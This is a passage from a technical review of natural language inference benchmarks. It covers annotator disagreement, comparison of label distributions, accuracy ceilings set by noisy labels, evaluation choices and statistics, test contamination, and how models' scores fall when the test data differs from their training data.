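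Nie, Zhou and Bansal then grouped the items by entropy. The models' accuracy fell from about 90% on the items where people agreed most to about 50% on those where people agreed least, which is little better than always giving the most frequent label. The models did badly on the low-agreement items partly because the labels they were scored against were close to arbitrary.

A few minority votes for a label are weak evidence that anyone would defend it, because some votes don't reflect a considered reading. The median worker spent only 10 seconds on an SNLI item and 13 on a MultiNLI item, and workers averaged about 92% accuracy on control items with a clear answer.

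Items that divide annotators are also hard to spot from their wording. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, tagged ChaosNLI items for negation, quantifiers such as "every" and "most", and similar structures. These features explained only a few percent of the differences in entropy between items. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) examined 1,000 ChaosNLI items for uncertainty over whether the two texts describe the same thing, as with the boats in the Pacific and the Atlantic. It attributed part of the disagreement to this uncertainty and found that annotators were especially likely to split between neutral and contradiction.

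### Forty errors by Llama 3.1 405B

Madaan and colleagues read 40 MultiNLI items that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from 2024, had got wrong. They found some ambiguity or room for interpretation in all 40.

In one example, the premise is "of course you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. The official label is contradiction, which 69 of ChaosNLI's 100 workers chose. The model answered neutral, as did the other 31 workers. In another example, the premise is that the speaker thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's, and the hypothesis is that the speaker expected to like Liddy's campaign the best. The model answered entailment, as did 66 workers, but the official label is neutral.

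Errors in the answer key can also inflate a model's score. In one example, the premise is "Sorry but that's how it is" and the hypothesis is that this is how things are and there are no apologies about it. The model got a point for answering contradiction, although more workers chose entailment (48) than contradiction (40).

The review is good evidence that many of these errors are debatable, but "some ambiguity" is an easy standard to meet. The three published examples all come from ChaosNLI, which contains only items that annotators had already disagreed on. If all 40 errors come from there, we would expect them all to seem ambiguous. A stronger test would mix in items the model got right and hide the model's answers from the reviewers.

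Replacing the original labels with ChaosNLI's majority labels raised the 405B model's accuracy from 64.0% to 69.7% on the MultiNLI items and from 64.6% to 67.3% on the SNLI items. Even with the better labels, the model disagreed with the majority on almost a third of the items.

### Asking annotators for their reasons

Vote counts can't distinguish a careless answer from an unusual but sound one. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, therefore had four annotators label 500 of ChaosNLI's MultiNLI items and write a one-sentence explanation for each label. Annotators could give an item more than one label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's explanations without names and judged whether each one made sense. A label counts as an error if none of the annotators who gave it endorsed their own explanation the second time.

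In one item, the premise is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the premise gives no maximum, and both later stood by that reason. A third chose contradiction because the premise says "5 or 6 cents, not $5", but later rejected their own reason. The contradiction label therefore counts as an error, although two of the other three annotators had accepted the explanation for it. This definition of an error relies on annotators to recognise their own mistakes, and they may also abandon a defensible view after reading other people's.

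Weber-Genzel and colleagues report self-identified errors on 188 of the 500 items (37.6%). This figure apparently includes every item on which an annotator rejected any of their own explanations. The annotators gave 878 labels, counting each label once per item, and only 129 of these were errors by the definition above, so at most 129 items (26%) can contain an erroneous label.

Removing the errors reduced the average number of labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50, so most of the variation remained. Agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement). Some increase is expected when annotators withdraw labels.

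Unpopular labels were often valid. Of the 100 labels with the fewest votes in ChaosNLI, only 35 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random 100. Ranking labels by a small model's confidence during training, as in dataset cartography, put about 24 errors in the top 100. GPT-4, given the explanations, put 46 there, almost as many as a ranking based on the other annotators' judgements (47). Over the full ranking, GPT-4 did clearly worse than the annotators, though it is now an old model.

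*Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) uses a version of VariErr released for a 2025 shared task on learning from disagreement.

### Comparing label distributions

On a divided item, one can compare the model's probabilities with the shares of people who chose each label. A common measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For a human distribution p and a model distribution q, with m = (p + q)/2 as their average,

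JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where KL(p‖m) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ)

With natural logarithms, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.69 for distributions with no label in common. Here is the calculation for the Cuba item, with invented model probabilities:

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, p | 0 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Model, q | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Average, m | 0.025 | 0.53 | 0.445 |

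KL(p‖m) = 0.31 ln(0.31/0.53) + 0.69 ln(0.69/0.445) = 0.136

KL(q‖m) = 0.05 ln(0.05/0.025) + 0.75 ln(0.75/0.53) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.445) = 0.135

The divergence is the average of the two, about 0.136. Many papers report its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0.37 here.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal found that when two crowds labelled the same MultiNLI items, their label distributions were 0.07 apart on average. Of the models they tested, which dated from 2018 to 2020, the best was 0.31 from the human distribution. That is slightly worse than giving every label a probability of one third, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

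Among the newer models that Madaan and colleagues tested, larger Llama and Mistral models did come closer to the human distributions. The match also improved steadily as they trained two other models from scratch. All six finished models beat the equal-probability baseline but remained much further from the human distribution than a second crowd would be. The size of that gap is uncertain because Madaan and colleagues call their measure a divergence but take the human figure from ChaosNLI, where it is a distance, the square root of the divergence. If they didn't take the square root of the models' figures, the true gap is larger than it appears.

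*A Rose by Any Other Name* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compared model predictions with the ChaosNLI distribution of human labels on 341 MultiNLI items. Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o were both about 0.26 from that distribution. GPT-4o's distance fell to 0.21 when its prompt included the VariErr annotators' labels and explanations. MultiNLI's own five labels per item were 0.28 away, so they estimated the distribution no better than the models did.

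It is debatable whether models should match these distributions. A probability of 50% can mean that half of readers would choose a label, or that the model is unsure which label is right. A distribution also mixes errors with ambiguity and honest disagreement. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that models should instead detect ambiguous items and identify the kind of ambiguity. Identifying the ambiguity would be more informative for an item like "almost half", where each reading has a definite answer.

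### Does adversarial training data make the match worse?

Li and Michael trained one RoBERTa on SNLI and MultiNLI, one on ANLI alone, and one on all three, then tested them on ChaosNLI. The three models had similar accuracy at every level of human agreement. However, the model trained only on ANLI was much more confident, and its probabilities were further from the human distributions, especially on items where annotators disagreed. The model trained on all three datasets didn't have this problem.

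One possible cause is ANLI's verification, which may have removed so many disputed items that the model rarely saw one. Another is that writers preferred clear-cut model mistakes from the start. The test also favoured the other two models, because ChaosNLI's items come from SNLI and MultiNLI. Li and Michael consider this explanation but note that a mismatch between datasets should have lowered accuracy too. Researchers usually combine ANLI with other training data, and in this experiment that was enough to avoid the overconfidence.

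### The ceiling from random labels

Picking one of two good labels at random limits the score of even a perfect model. Suppose a share d of the items has two equally well-supported labels. The model can get every other item right, but it will match the random choice only half the time on these:

best expected accuracy = (1 − d) × 1 + d × ½ = 1 − d/2

Wrong labels lower the ceiling further, by their full share, because a perfect model loses the point every time.

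When WANLI's two reviewers chose different labels, Liu and colleagues kept one at random. The reviewers' kappa of 0.60 gives a rough idea of how often this happened. If both reviewers used the labels in the same proportions as the test set (37.2% entailment, 47.9% neutral and 14.9% contradiction), they would agree by chance on 0.372² + 0.479² + 0.149², or 39%, of items. A kappa of 0.60 then implies agreement on 0.39 + 0.60 × 0.61, or about 76%. The disagreement rate, d, is therefore about 0.24, and the ceiling is about 88%.

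The formula assumes that both labels are equally well supported. To see whether a third reviewer would help, two of the researchers relabelled 80 of the disputed items. They agreed with each other on only 49%, and in 12% of cases the four annotations included all three possible labels. They concluded that many of the items were truly ambiguous and that a third reviewer would rarely settle them.

Even 88% is probably too high, because it assumes that every item the reviewers agreed on has only one good label. Two people choosing at random between two equally good labels will agree half the time. If such items caused all the disagreement, they would make up about 49% of the data, and the ceiling would be only 76%. A RoBERTa model trained on WANLI scored 75.4% on WANLI's test set. That score could be 12 points below the ceiling or almost at it.

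ANLI's ceiling is probably higher, since at least two verifiers had to confirm each test label. Li and Michael cite an estimate by Williams and colleagues that about 5% of ANLI's items could reasonably have several labels. If the answer key is equally likely to contain either of two labels for each of these items, the ceiling is 97.5%. The estimate comes from a single expert, and a large crowd might find more disagreement. Chen and colleagues noted in 2024 that they had no human label distributions for ANLI to check against. But even if the true share were 20%, the ceiling would be 90%. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 67.1% on round 3, so evenly split labels alone can't explain most of its errors.

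## Running the test and reporting the score

A model's score also depends on the prompt, the training run and the method used to extract its answer. Changing any one of these can change accuracy by ten points or more, even with the same items and labels.

### Choices to make before seeing any results

Anyone reporting a score should name the exact model and the labelled data used to fine-tune it, because that data determines which tests are out of distribution. For a prompted model, they should publish the whole prompt and the source of any solved examples.

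Hosted models can change or disappear. Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, lost access to one model partway through their study when OpenAI stopped supporting it, and had to apply to use it again. A saved model doesn't always give the same score either. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, reran the RoBERTa model released with ANLI, and its scores on the three rounds differed from the published ones by 0.3, 0.4 and 1.1 points. A one-point difference between two papers may therefore not reflect a difference between the models.

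Researchers should not use the OOD scores to choose the prompt, the number of examples or when to stop training. They can use held-out items from the training dataset instead. Boglioni and colleagues, for example, tested each model at the point in training where its in-distribution accuracy was highest. The accuracy of their OPT models on other datasets rose and fell during training, so picking the best point for each test would have inflated the scores.

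Choosing a prompt by its score on the test items can also inflate the reported result. Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026), in *The ROI of Small Examples*, gave six open models solved examples of four lengths and varied how many they included. On ANLI round 3, the best setting for each model beat zero-shot prompting by 2.4 to 6.8 points of macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. They seem to have picked the best setting by its score on the same items, so some of the gain is probably luck.

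Datasets and models don't all number the labels in the same order. If someone swaps entailment and contradiction by mistake, a model that is 90% accurate will score about a third, which looks like guessing. Running the in-distribution test first catches this mistake.

Each dataset and each ANLI round needs its own score, reported alongside the scores from random guessing and from always choosing the most frequent label. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) describes a small model, fine-tuned on SNLI, that scored about 90% there but 28.5%, 33.0% and 32.8% on ANLI's three rounds. On 1,000 items, random guessing would rarely score more than three points away from 33.3%, so the model did worse than chance on round 1 and about as well as chance on the other two. Reporting only the average, 31.4%, would make the model look like it was guessing.

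When the labels are unbalanced, a model's accuracy needs to be compared with the score from always giving the most frequent label. *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference* (Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez, 2025) reports that Vega v2, the leader on an older entailment benchmark, scored 43.3% on a two-label diagnostic set. Always answering "non-entailment" would have scored 58.3%, and always answering "entailment" 41.7%. Vega v2 was probably answering "entailment" almost every time, since its score is close to the second figure.

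### Scoring HANS with two labels

HANS merges neutral and contradiction because the difference between them was often unclear. If the premise is "The actor was helped by the judge" and the hypothesis is "The actor helped the judge", the actor may also have helped the judge, which would make the pair neutral. But the premise suggests that the actor didn't, so contradiction is also defensible.

A model trained on MultiNLI chooses among three labels. McCoy and colleagues took its most probable label and counted both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. They could instead have added the probabilities of those two labels. Suppose a model gives 0.40 to entailment, 0.35 to neutral and 0.25 to contradiction. The first method counts its answer as entailment, but the second counts it as non-entailment because neutral and contradiction add up to 0.60. The choice made little difference to their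 results, because their models almost always gave one label more than half the probability. It could matter more for a less confident model.

Merging neutral and contradiction into non-entailment also changes how accurate guessing is on each class. A model that guesses evenly among the three labels will get 33% of HANS's entailment items and 67% of its non-entailment items right, though its overall score will still be 50%.

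An experiment by Mueller and colleagues shows that the overall score can hide opposite errors. They gave ten language models from 2022 and 2023 eight solved MultiNLI examples, then tested them on 600 HANS items, 100 for each combination of heuristic and label. In a second version, the prompt also showed written reasoning about the sentences before each answer, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. The table shows seven of the ten models.

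| Model | Entailment | Non-entailment | Entailment, with reasoning | Non-entailment, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) | 56% | 82% | 99% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5 (code-davinci-002) | 92% | 81% | 97% | 59% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82% | 39% | 8% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 64% | 97% | 58% |
| Flan-PaLM | 100% | 39% | 100% | 46% |
| Llama 2 70B | 94% | 68% | 98% | 51% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 89% | 69% | 68% | 79% |

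Without written reasoning, GPT-3 and Flan-PaLM both averaged about 69%. Flan-PaLM had the bias towards "entailment" that HANS is designed to detect, while GPT-3 was biased towards "non-entailment".

Chain-of-thought prompting lowered accuracy on non-entailment items for eight of the ten models. Each figure comes from only 300 items, so GPT-4's six-point drop could be chance, but several others fell by 17 points or more. Mueller and colleagues conclude that this prompting can make models rely more on the heuristics. That fits GPT-3, which switched to answering "entailment" almost every time, but not GPT-3.5 Turbo, which got more than 90% of both kinds of item wrong. A model that always gave the same label would get one kind entirely right, so most of Turbo's answers were probably not in a usable form. These models predate the reasoning models of the past two years, which are trained to reason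 before answering, so the result may not apply to those.

### Solved examples and answer preferences

Madaan and colleagues measured how much solved examples help. They tested six Llama and Mistral base models from 2023 and 2024, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The prompt listed the possible labels as lettered choices, and the model's answer was the letter it gave the highest probability. The five benchmarks were SNLI, MultiNLI, HANS, ANLI round 3 and αNLI, in which the model picks the more plausible explanation for two observations.

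Without examples, the models did poorly on everything except αNLI. Accuracy rose sharply with one example, improved little after the third or fourth, and levelled off at around ten. On ANLI round 3, no model exceeded 70% with any number of examples. Testing the models only without examples would have badly underestimated them.

One likely reason is that the examples show a base model what kind of answer to give. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found some evidence for this in OLMo 3 32B, a base model released in 2025. With five examples, its accuracy on ANLI's three rounds rose from 74.0%, 61.1% and 56.8% to 75.0%, 64.4% and 60.8%. Deleting every noun from the examples makes many of them impossible to follow, but the model still scored 75.1%, 62.8% and 60.8%, so the examples can't have taught it much about inference.

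A model may also prefer one answer whatever the item. Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, correct for this by adding a fixed number to each label's score:

prediction = the label y with the highest s_y(x) + c_y

Here s_y(x) is the log-probability that the model gives to answer y on item x, and c_y is an offset that is the same for every item. They choose the offsets so that the model gives each label about as often as it should, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers to individual items. In their example, the correct answer to a logic puzzle is "true", but the model scores "unknown" highest, at −3.49, with "true" at −5.89 and "false" at −6.18. Adding offsets of 3.25 for "true" and 1.55 for "false" raises those scores to −2.64 and −4.63. "Unknown" stays at −3.49, so "true" now has the highest score.

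Before the correction, Qwen3.5-9B answered "unknown" to 999 of 1,000 such puzzles. Offsets fitted to ANLI round 1 raised the smaller Qwen3.5-4B's score on round 2 from 47.8% to 57.1%.

Yan and colleagues argue that many apparent failures of reasoning are really failures to express the answer. On ANLI this can explain only some of the errors, since the corrected model still got 43% of the items wrong. The correction depends on knowing how common each label is. Assuming that the labels are equally common suits ANLI, but on WANLI, where only 15% of items are contradictions, it would make the model answer "contradiction" too often.

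### Sampling error and paired comparisons

Even a carefully run test contains a limited number of items, and another sample of similar items would give a slightly different score. For an accuracy p on n items, the 95% interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

ANLI round 3 has 1,200 test items. At 60% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,200) = 0.0141, so the 95% confidence interval is about ±2.8 points, or 57.2% to 62.8%. At the same accuracy, the interval is ±3.0 points for each of the first two rounds, which have 1,000 items, and ±1.4 points for WANLI, which has 5,000. For HANS's 30,000 items the formula gives ±0.6 points, which is far too narrow because the formula treats items from the same template as independent.

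Comparing two separate intervals is a poor way to compare two models tested on the same items. Both models get many of the same items right and many of the same ones wrong, and those items don't help to separate them. McNemar's test uses only the items that exactly one model got right. If A alone got b items right and B alone got c right, the statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Suppose A scores 62% and B scores 60% on the 1,200 items of round 3, a difference of 24 items.

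| Items that only A got right | Items that only B got right | χ² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 48 | 4.41 | 0.04 |
| 252 | 228 | 1.10 | 0.29 |

Both rows show the same two-point lead, but it is much more convincing when the models rarely differ. The separate intervals would overlap in both cases. Researchers should publish the answers to individual items, because readers can't calculate b and c from two accuracies.

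When a paper makes many comparisons, some differences will be significant by chance. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026) makes 30 comparisons among four fine-tuned models, so it divides the 0.05 significance threshold by 30 to get about 0.0017. At that threshold, neither row of the table would show a significant difference.

### Variation between training runs

McNemar's test can show that one trained model beats another, but not that its training method is better, because training the same models again might reverse the result. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy and colleagues trained 100 BERTs that scored within about a point of each other on MultiNLI. On average, two of them gave the same label to 93.1% of the MultiNLI development items. On HANS's non-entailment items for lexical overlap, the same models scored from 5% to 55%. A researcher who trained only one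 of them could have reported either figure, and could not have predicted which from its MultiNLI score.

Scores can vary with the random seed used in training, so it is better to train several times with different seeds and report the mean and the spread. Three runs are common but often too few. If the standard deviation between runs is 10 points, the 95% confidence interval for the mean is about ±25 points with three runs and ±7 with ten.

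Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns found by UNMASK to train a BERT model to rely on them less. It averaged 54.3% on the same HANS items over three runs, with a spread of ±18.9 points. A simpler way of finding patterns led to 40.1%, but they ran it with only one seed, so UNMASK's 14-point lead could be due to chance.

The choice of solved examples affects a prompted model's score much as the training seed affects a fine-tuned model's. Madaan and colleagues drew one random set for each number of examples and used it throughout, so small differences between, for example, four and ten examples may depend on which ones they drew. Perez and colleagues repeated each setting with five random draws, which is safer.

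### Has the model seen the test?

ANLI and HANS have been public for years, so a language model may have read their items during pretraining. Madaan and colleagues looked for this kind of contamination by searching for 8-grams, sequences of eight consecutive tokens (words or parts of words), that occurred in both the test and the training data. The search requires access to the training data, so they ran it on two models they had trained themselves, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. It has three steps:

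1. For each test item, calculate the percentage of its tokens that belong to an 8-gram found in the training data.
2. Set a threshold, and count items above it as contaminated.
3. Subtract the model's accuracy on the clean items from its accuracy on all items. A large positive difference suggests that contamination has inflated the score.

HANS had almost no overlap with the training data. Large parts of SNLI and MultiNLI counted as contaminated at low thresholds, but the contamination made no difference to accuracy. This result means little for the smaller model, which still scored at chance on all three datasets and so had no above-chance accuracy to inflate.

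On ANLI, almost every item shared at least one 8-gram with the training data, probably because the premises come from public sources, mostly Wikipedia, which language models routinely train on. If a 60-token premise is copied from Wikipedia and the hypothesis adds 10 new tokens, 86% of the item matches, even if the model has never seen the hypothesis or the label. At the lowest threshold, the estimated inflation rose sharply, but very few clean items remained. With 30 clean items, for example, an accuracy of 60% would have a margin of error of about 18 points. Madaan and colleagues reasonably dismiss the jump as an artefact, but with so few clean items, the check can't rule out contamination on ANLI either.

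Searching for the hypotheses separately is more informative, since the writers composed them for the dataset. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did this by searching for 13-word sequences in OLMo 2's public training data.

| | Premises found | Hypotheses of at least 13 words found |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 21% | 18 of 448 |
| ANLI round 1 | 72% | 10 of 273 |
| ANLI round 2 | 71% | 5 of 218 |
| ANLI round 3 | 34% | 3 of 228 |

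The search found many of the premises but few of the long hypotheses, which suggests that the model was trained on the sources but on few of the test items. Round 3 has fewer matches because many of its premises aren't from Wikipedia. However, most hypotheses are too short for this search, and it would miss a reworded copy.

When the training data is private, researchers have to rely on indirect signs that a model has seen the test items. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis hid one word in each item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to restore it. On datasets of sentence pairs, it found the exact word 43% to 70% of the time, but this is weak evidence of memorisation because the hidden word often appeared in the other sentence. When they hid only words that occurred nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to between 23% and 35% and was about the same for ANLI as for MultiNLI.

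### Scores in late 2026

The newest ANLI scores also come from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, who tested eight language models in November 2026, six of which are in the table. They used one prompt with no solved examples and required every model except Grok 4.7 to answer without reasoning first.

| Model | ANLI, average of three rounds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.2% | 88.9% |
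| GPT-4o | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 63.6% | 80.7% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 61.6% | 89.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.7% | 74.2% |

These scores depend on the test set-up as well as the models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat the 2019 RoBERTa by less than two points on ANLI, but RoBERTa had been trained on ANLI's training data. DeepSeek was given no examples, had its reasoning switched off and strongly favoured certain answers. Grok's lead over Qwen is uncertain because Grok answered only the first 400 items of each task.

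Grok was also the only model to score higher on ANLI than on MultiNLI. This may be because its reasoning leads it to apply a stricter standard of entailment than MultiNLI's crowd workers used, but nobody has tested this explanation.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis don't give Grok's score for each round. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the 2025 model that Stacey and colleagues tested, scored 67.1% on round 3, about six points below its three-round average. If Grok's round 3 score was also about six points below its average, it would be slightly above 70%, a level that none of Madaan and colleagues' models exceeded.

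Recent results on the other two sets, HANS and WANLI, are sparse. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports 52.3% on HANS for Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, without separating the two labels. Gemini 2.0 Flash's 65.4% is among the most recent WANLI scores. Published results for the strongest models of late 2026 are hard to find, so the older figures shouldn't be taken as the limit of what models can do.

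Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested their eight models on new items that none of the models could have seen. On the 148 items written to avoid giveaway words, every model scored between 93% and 98%. This is good evidence that current models can draw ordinary inferences without having memorised the items. But the set is easy by design, because it includes only items on which volunteer annotators agreed with the intended label and reported no problem.

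## What a score shows about generalisation

Researchers usually report an OOD score as a drop from the model's score on an in-distribution test set. The score may drop because the new items differ from the training data, because they are harder for every model, including one trained on similar items, or for both reasons.

### Source drop and target drop

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, separate the two causes by adding a third score. SS is the score of a model trained and tested on the source dataset, ST is the same model's score on the target dataset, and TT is the score of a model trained and tested on the target. Then

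source drop = SS − ST

target drop = TT − ST

source drop = target drop + (SS − TT)

The last term, SS − TT, measures how much harder the target dataset is than the source when each model is tested on the kind of data it was trained on. In their example, a model trained on dataset A scores 90 on A and 75 on both B and C, so the source drop is 15 points in each case. A model trained on B scores 80 on B, so the target drop is 5. A model trained on C scores only 70 on C, 5 points below the model trained on A, so the target drop is −5.

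Scores from earlier sections show how different the two drops can be in NLI.

| Model and shift | SS | ST | TT | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, MultiNLI to WANLI | 90.2% | 64.6% | 75.4% | 25.6 | 10.8 |
| Recurrent network, SNLI to SICK | 77.6% | 46.7% | 71.3% | 30.9 | 24.6 |
| ESIM, MultiNLI to SNLI | 72.3% | 60.7% | 86.7% | 11.6 | 26.0 |

On WANLI, the change of dataset accounts for at most 10.8 of the 25.6 points. The other 14.8 remain even for a model trained on WANLI. The 10.8 and 14.8 are approximate because the 90.2% comes from a separate training run. For ESIM, the change of dataset has the opposite effect, because SNLI is the easier dataset and this hides more than half of the target drop.

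The 10.8-point gap between training on MultiNLI (64.6%) and training on WANLI (75.4%) is not a pure measure of generalisation either. Liu and colleagues built WANLI from items on which the predictions of a RoBERTa-large trained on MultiNLI were unstable, and the model that scored 64.6% is a close copy of that one. A model trained on WANLI also learns the reviewers' labelling conventions and how rare contradictions are. Both effects could make the gap too large. On the other hand, WANLI's training set is only about a quarter the size of MultiNLI's, and a larger one might raise the 75.4% and widen the gap. The remaining 14.8 points of the drop may come from harder inferences, but also from labels picked at random when the reviewers disagreed.

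A target drop can even result largely from artefacts. In ANLI's third round, RoBERTa gained 22 points once its training data included FEVER and ANLI, but a hypothesis-only model trained on the same data scored almost as high. Most of that target drop could therefore reflect clues in ANLI's hypotheses that a model couldn't have learned from SNLI and MultiNLI alone.

### Do challenge sets exaggerate the problem?

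Calderon and colleagues argue that testing only on hard targets makes the average source drop larger than the average target drop. The source drop is how far a model's score on the target falls below its score on the dataset it was trained on, and the target drop is how far it falls below the score of a model trained on the target. If researchers test every dataset in a collection as both source and target, the two averages are equal, because each dataset's own score enters both equally often.

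Their NLI experiment used five MultiNLI genres, with 50,000 training items from each. RoBERTa-large had an average F1 score of 89.3% within a genre and 87.8% across genres. Its worst source drop, the fall from its score on the training genre to its score on a new one, was 4.8 points. Its worst target drop, the gap between its score on a new genre and that of a model trained on that genre, was 2.9 points. Across the fine-tuned models, differences in genre difficulty explained 83% of the variation in source drops but only 6% of the variation in target drops. A model's score on a new genre had a correlation of 0.82 with the score of a model trained on that genre, and −0.28 with its own score on the genre it was trained on.

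The 83% is less striking than it looks, because the source drop includes the difficulty term by definition. When the target drops are all small, difficulty must explain most of the variation in source drops. The target drops were small here because MultiNLI's genres share a pool of writers and a collection procedure. In sentiment analysis, where the shifts were larger, difficulty explained only 34% of the variation.

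The benchmark also deliberately excludes challenge sets, so the claim about them is an extrapolation. It seems roughly right for WANLI but doesn't fit HANS, on which BERT scored about 55% after ordinary training and 100% after McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added items from the HANS templates to its training data. HANS is easy for a model trained on it, and the target drop is 45 points, compared with a source drop of about 29. The source drop also compares a three-label test with a two-label one, on which guessing scores higher. The target drop avoids this problem because both scores come from the same test.

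### What fine-tuning gains and loses

Most of the drops described so far are for models that learned NLI from a labelled training set. A large language model can do the task before any such training, so its scores before and after fine-tuning can be compared. Stacey and colleagues did this for two models, fine-tuning them on 10,000 SNLI items and testing them on two groups of OOD tests, which they call "Challenge" and "Standard". The study's 2025 release and the version published in 2026 report the same trade-off.

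| Model | SNLI | Challenge average | Standard average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 85.0% | 64.8% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 92.5% | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, prompted | 82.4% | 76.9% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, fine-tuned | 92.6% | 65.9% | 81.4% |

GPT-4o-mini and Gemini both improved a lot on SNLI but did worse on the Challenge tests, where Gemini's score fell by 11 points. On the Standard tests, GPT-4o-mini's score fell by three points and Gemini's rose by two.

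The Challenge averages combine quite different changes:

| Test | Change for GPT-4o-mini | Change for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI, average of three rounds | −6.6 | −6.7 |
| WANLI | −4.3 | −2.8 |
| COPA-NLI | −7.4 | −16.5 |
| INLI, implied entailments | +0.6 | −26.3 |

The two models lost almost the same amount on ANLI. About two thirds of Gemini's total loss came from COPA-NLI and the implied part of INLI, where "entailment" covers more than it does in SNLI. A model that has learned SNLI's stricter rule will lose points there for applying it. The MultiNLI results support this explanation. MultiNLI's labels mean much the same as SNLI's, and fine-tuning on SNLI raised both models' scores on it, with Gemini gaining about five points on the training genres.

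A different labelling rule is a less convincing explanation for the loss on ANLI. The fine-tuned models may instead have learned SNLI's shortcuts or become used to one-sentence premises. The experiment also changed how the models answered, as well as their training. The prompted models saw three solved examples with written reasoning and reasoned before answering, whereas the fine-tuned models seem to have given a label directly, so some of the loss may come from no longer reasoning in writing. Testing the original models without written reasoning would show how much of the loss this explains.

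The amount of training data made little difference to GPT-4o-mini's Challenge average, which was 59.7% after 5,000 SNLI items and 59.6% after 10,000 or 20,000. If shortcuts built up gradually during fine-tuning, we would expect the score to keep falling with more data. A model could adopt a new labelling rule or answer format much faster.

Fine-tuning does not always harm generalisation. Stacey and colleagues cite an experiment in which Mosbach and colleagues used 16 examples either for fine-tuning or in the prompt. With larger models, fine-tuning led to better OOD scores than prompting.

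### Encoder models against language models

Stacey and colleagues also fine-tuned three encoder models on all 550,000 SNLI training items. The best of them, DeBERTa-large, scored 93.1% on SNLI, slightly more than any of the language models. Its Challenge average was 48.4%, 11 points below the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and 17 below the fine-tuned Gemini, although it had trained on 55 times as many items. Stacey and colleagues conclude that encoder models are no longer suitable baselines for research on robustness.

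This is sensible advice for anyone choosing a baseline, but the advantage varies by test. On the Standard tests, DeBERTa-large averaged 79.5% and GPT-4o-mini 79.6%, and on WANLI DeBERTa-large was a point ahead. GPT-4o-mini led by 16 points on ANLI and by an average of 6.5 points on the other three Challenge tests, where its lead came entirely from COPA-NLI and the implied part of INLI. ANLI's writers were trying to fool encoder models, so ANLI may overstate how far behind encoders are in general.

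The comparison doesn't show why the language models did better than the encoders. The language models are much larger, and their developers trained them on far more text and to follow instructions on many tasks, possibly including NLI. Their training data may also have included some of the test items. The encoders were trained for much longer on the patterns peculiar to SNLI.

An older experiment separates two of these factors, though at a much smaller scale. In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) compared models at equal in-distribution accuracy. They trained each model on samples of different sizes, plotted its OOD score against its in-distribution score, and interpolated between the points. If two models score 80% on the in-distribution test, but one scores 65% on the OOD test and the other 60%, the first is more robust.

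In one study's NLI experiments, researchers trained models on SNLI or MultiNLI and tested them on the other dataset, on HANS and on MedNLI, which is built from clinical notes. Larger BERT models needed less training data to reach a given accuracy, but at equal accuracy they were no more robust on average than smaller ones. RoBERTa models pretrained on more text, in a range from 10 million to a billion tokens, were more robust at equal accuracy. This suggests that the amount of pretraining data may matter more for robustness than model size. However, the largest model in the size comparison was BERT-large, and current language models are thousands of times bigger.

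Calderon and colleagues found that larger fine-tuned models had smaller drops, which seems to contradict the result on model size. However, they didn't hold in-distribution accuracy constant. A larger model can score higher on both in-distribution and new data, yet do no better on the new data than its in-distribution accuracy would predict.

### What is out of distribution for a language model?

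A prompted language model has no labelled training set to compare the test with, and its pretraining data are usually private. Yuan and colleagues consider only a shift in time certain for such a model, when the test contains material published after the model's training data ends. Even then, the new items may be very similar in kind to the training data.

One can instead define the shift relative to the solved examples in the prompt. Calderon and colleagues put four examples from one MultiNLI genre in the prompt and took the test items from another. GPT-4's average F1 score was 86.0% in this setup, compared with 87.0% when the examples and test items came from the same genre.

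Yuan and colleagues tried larger shifts. They gave three language models of the time solved examples from MultiNLI, then solved examples from the test's own training set.

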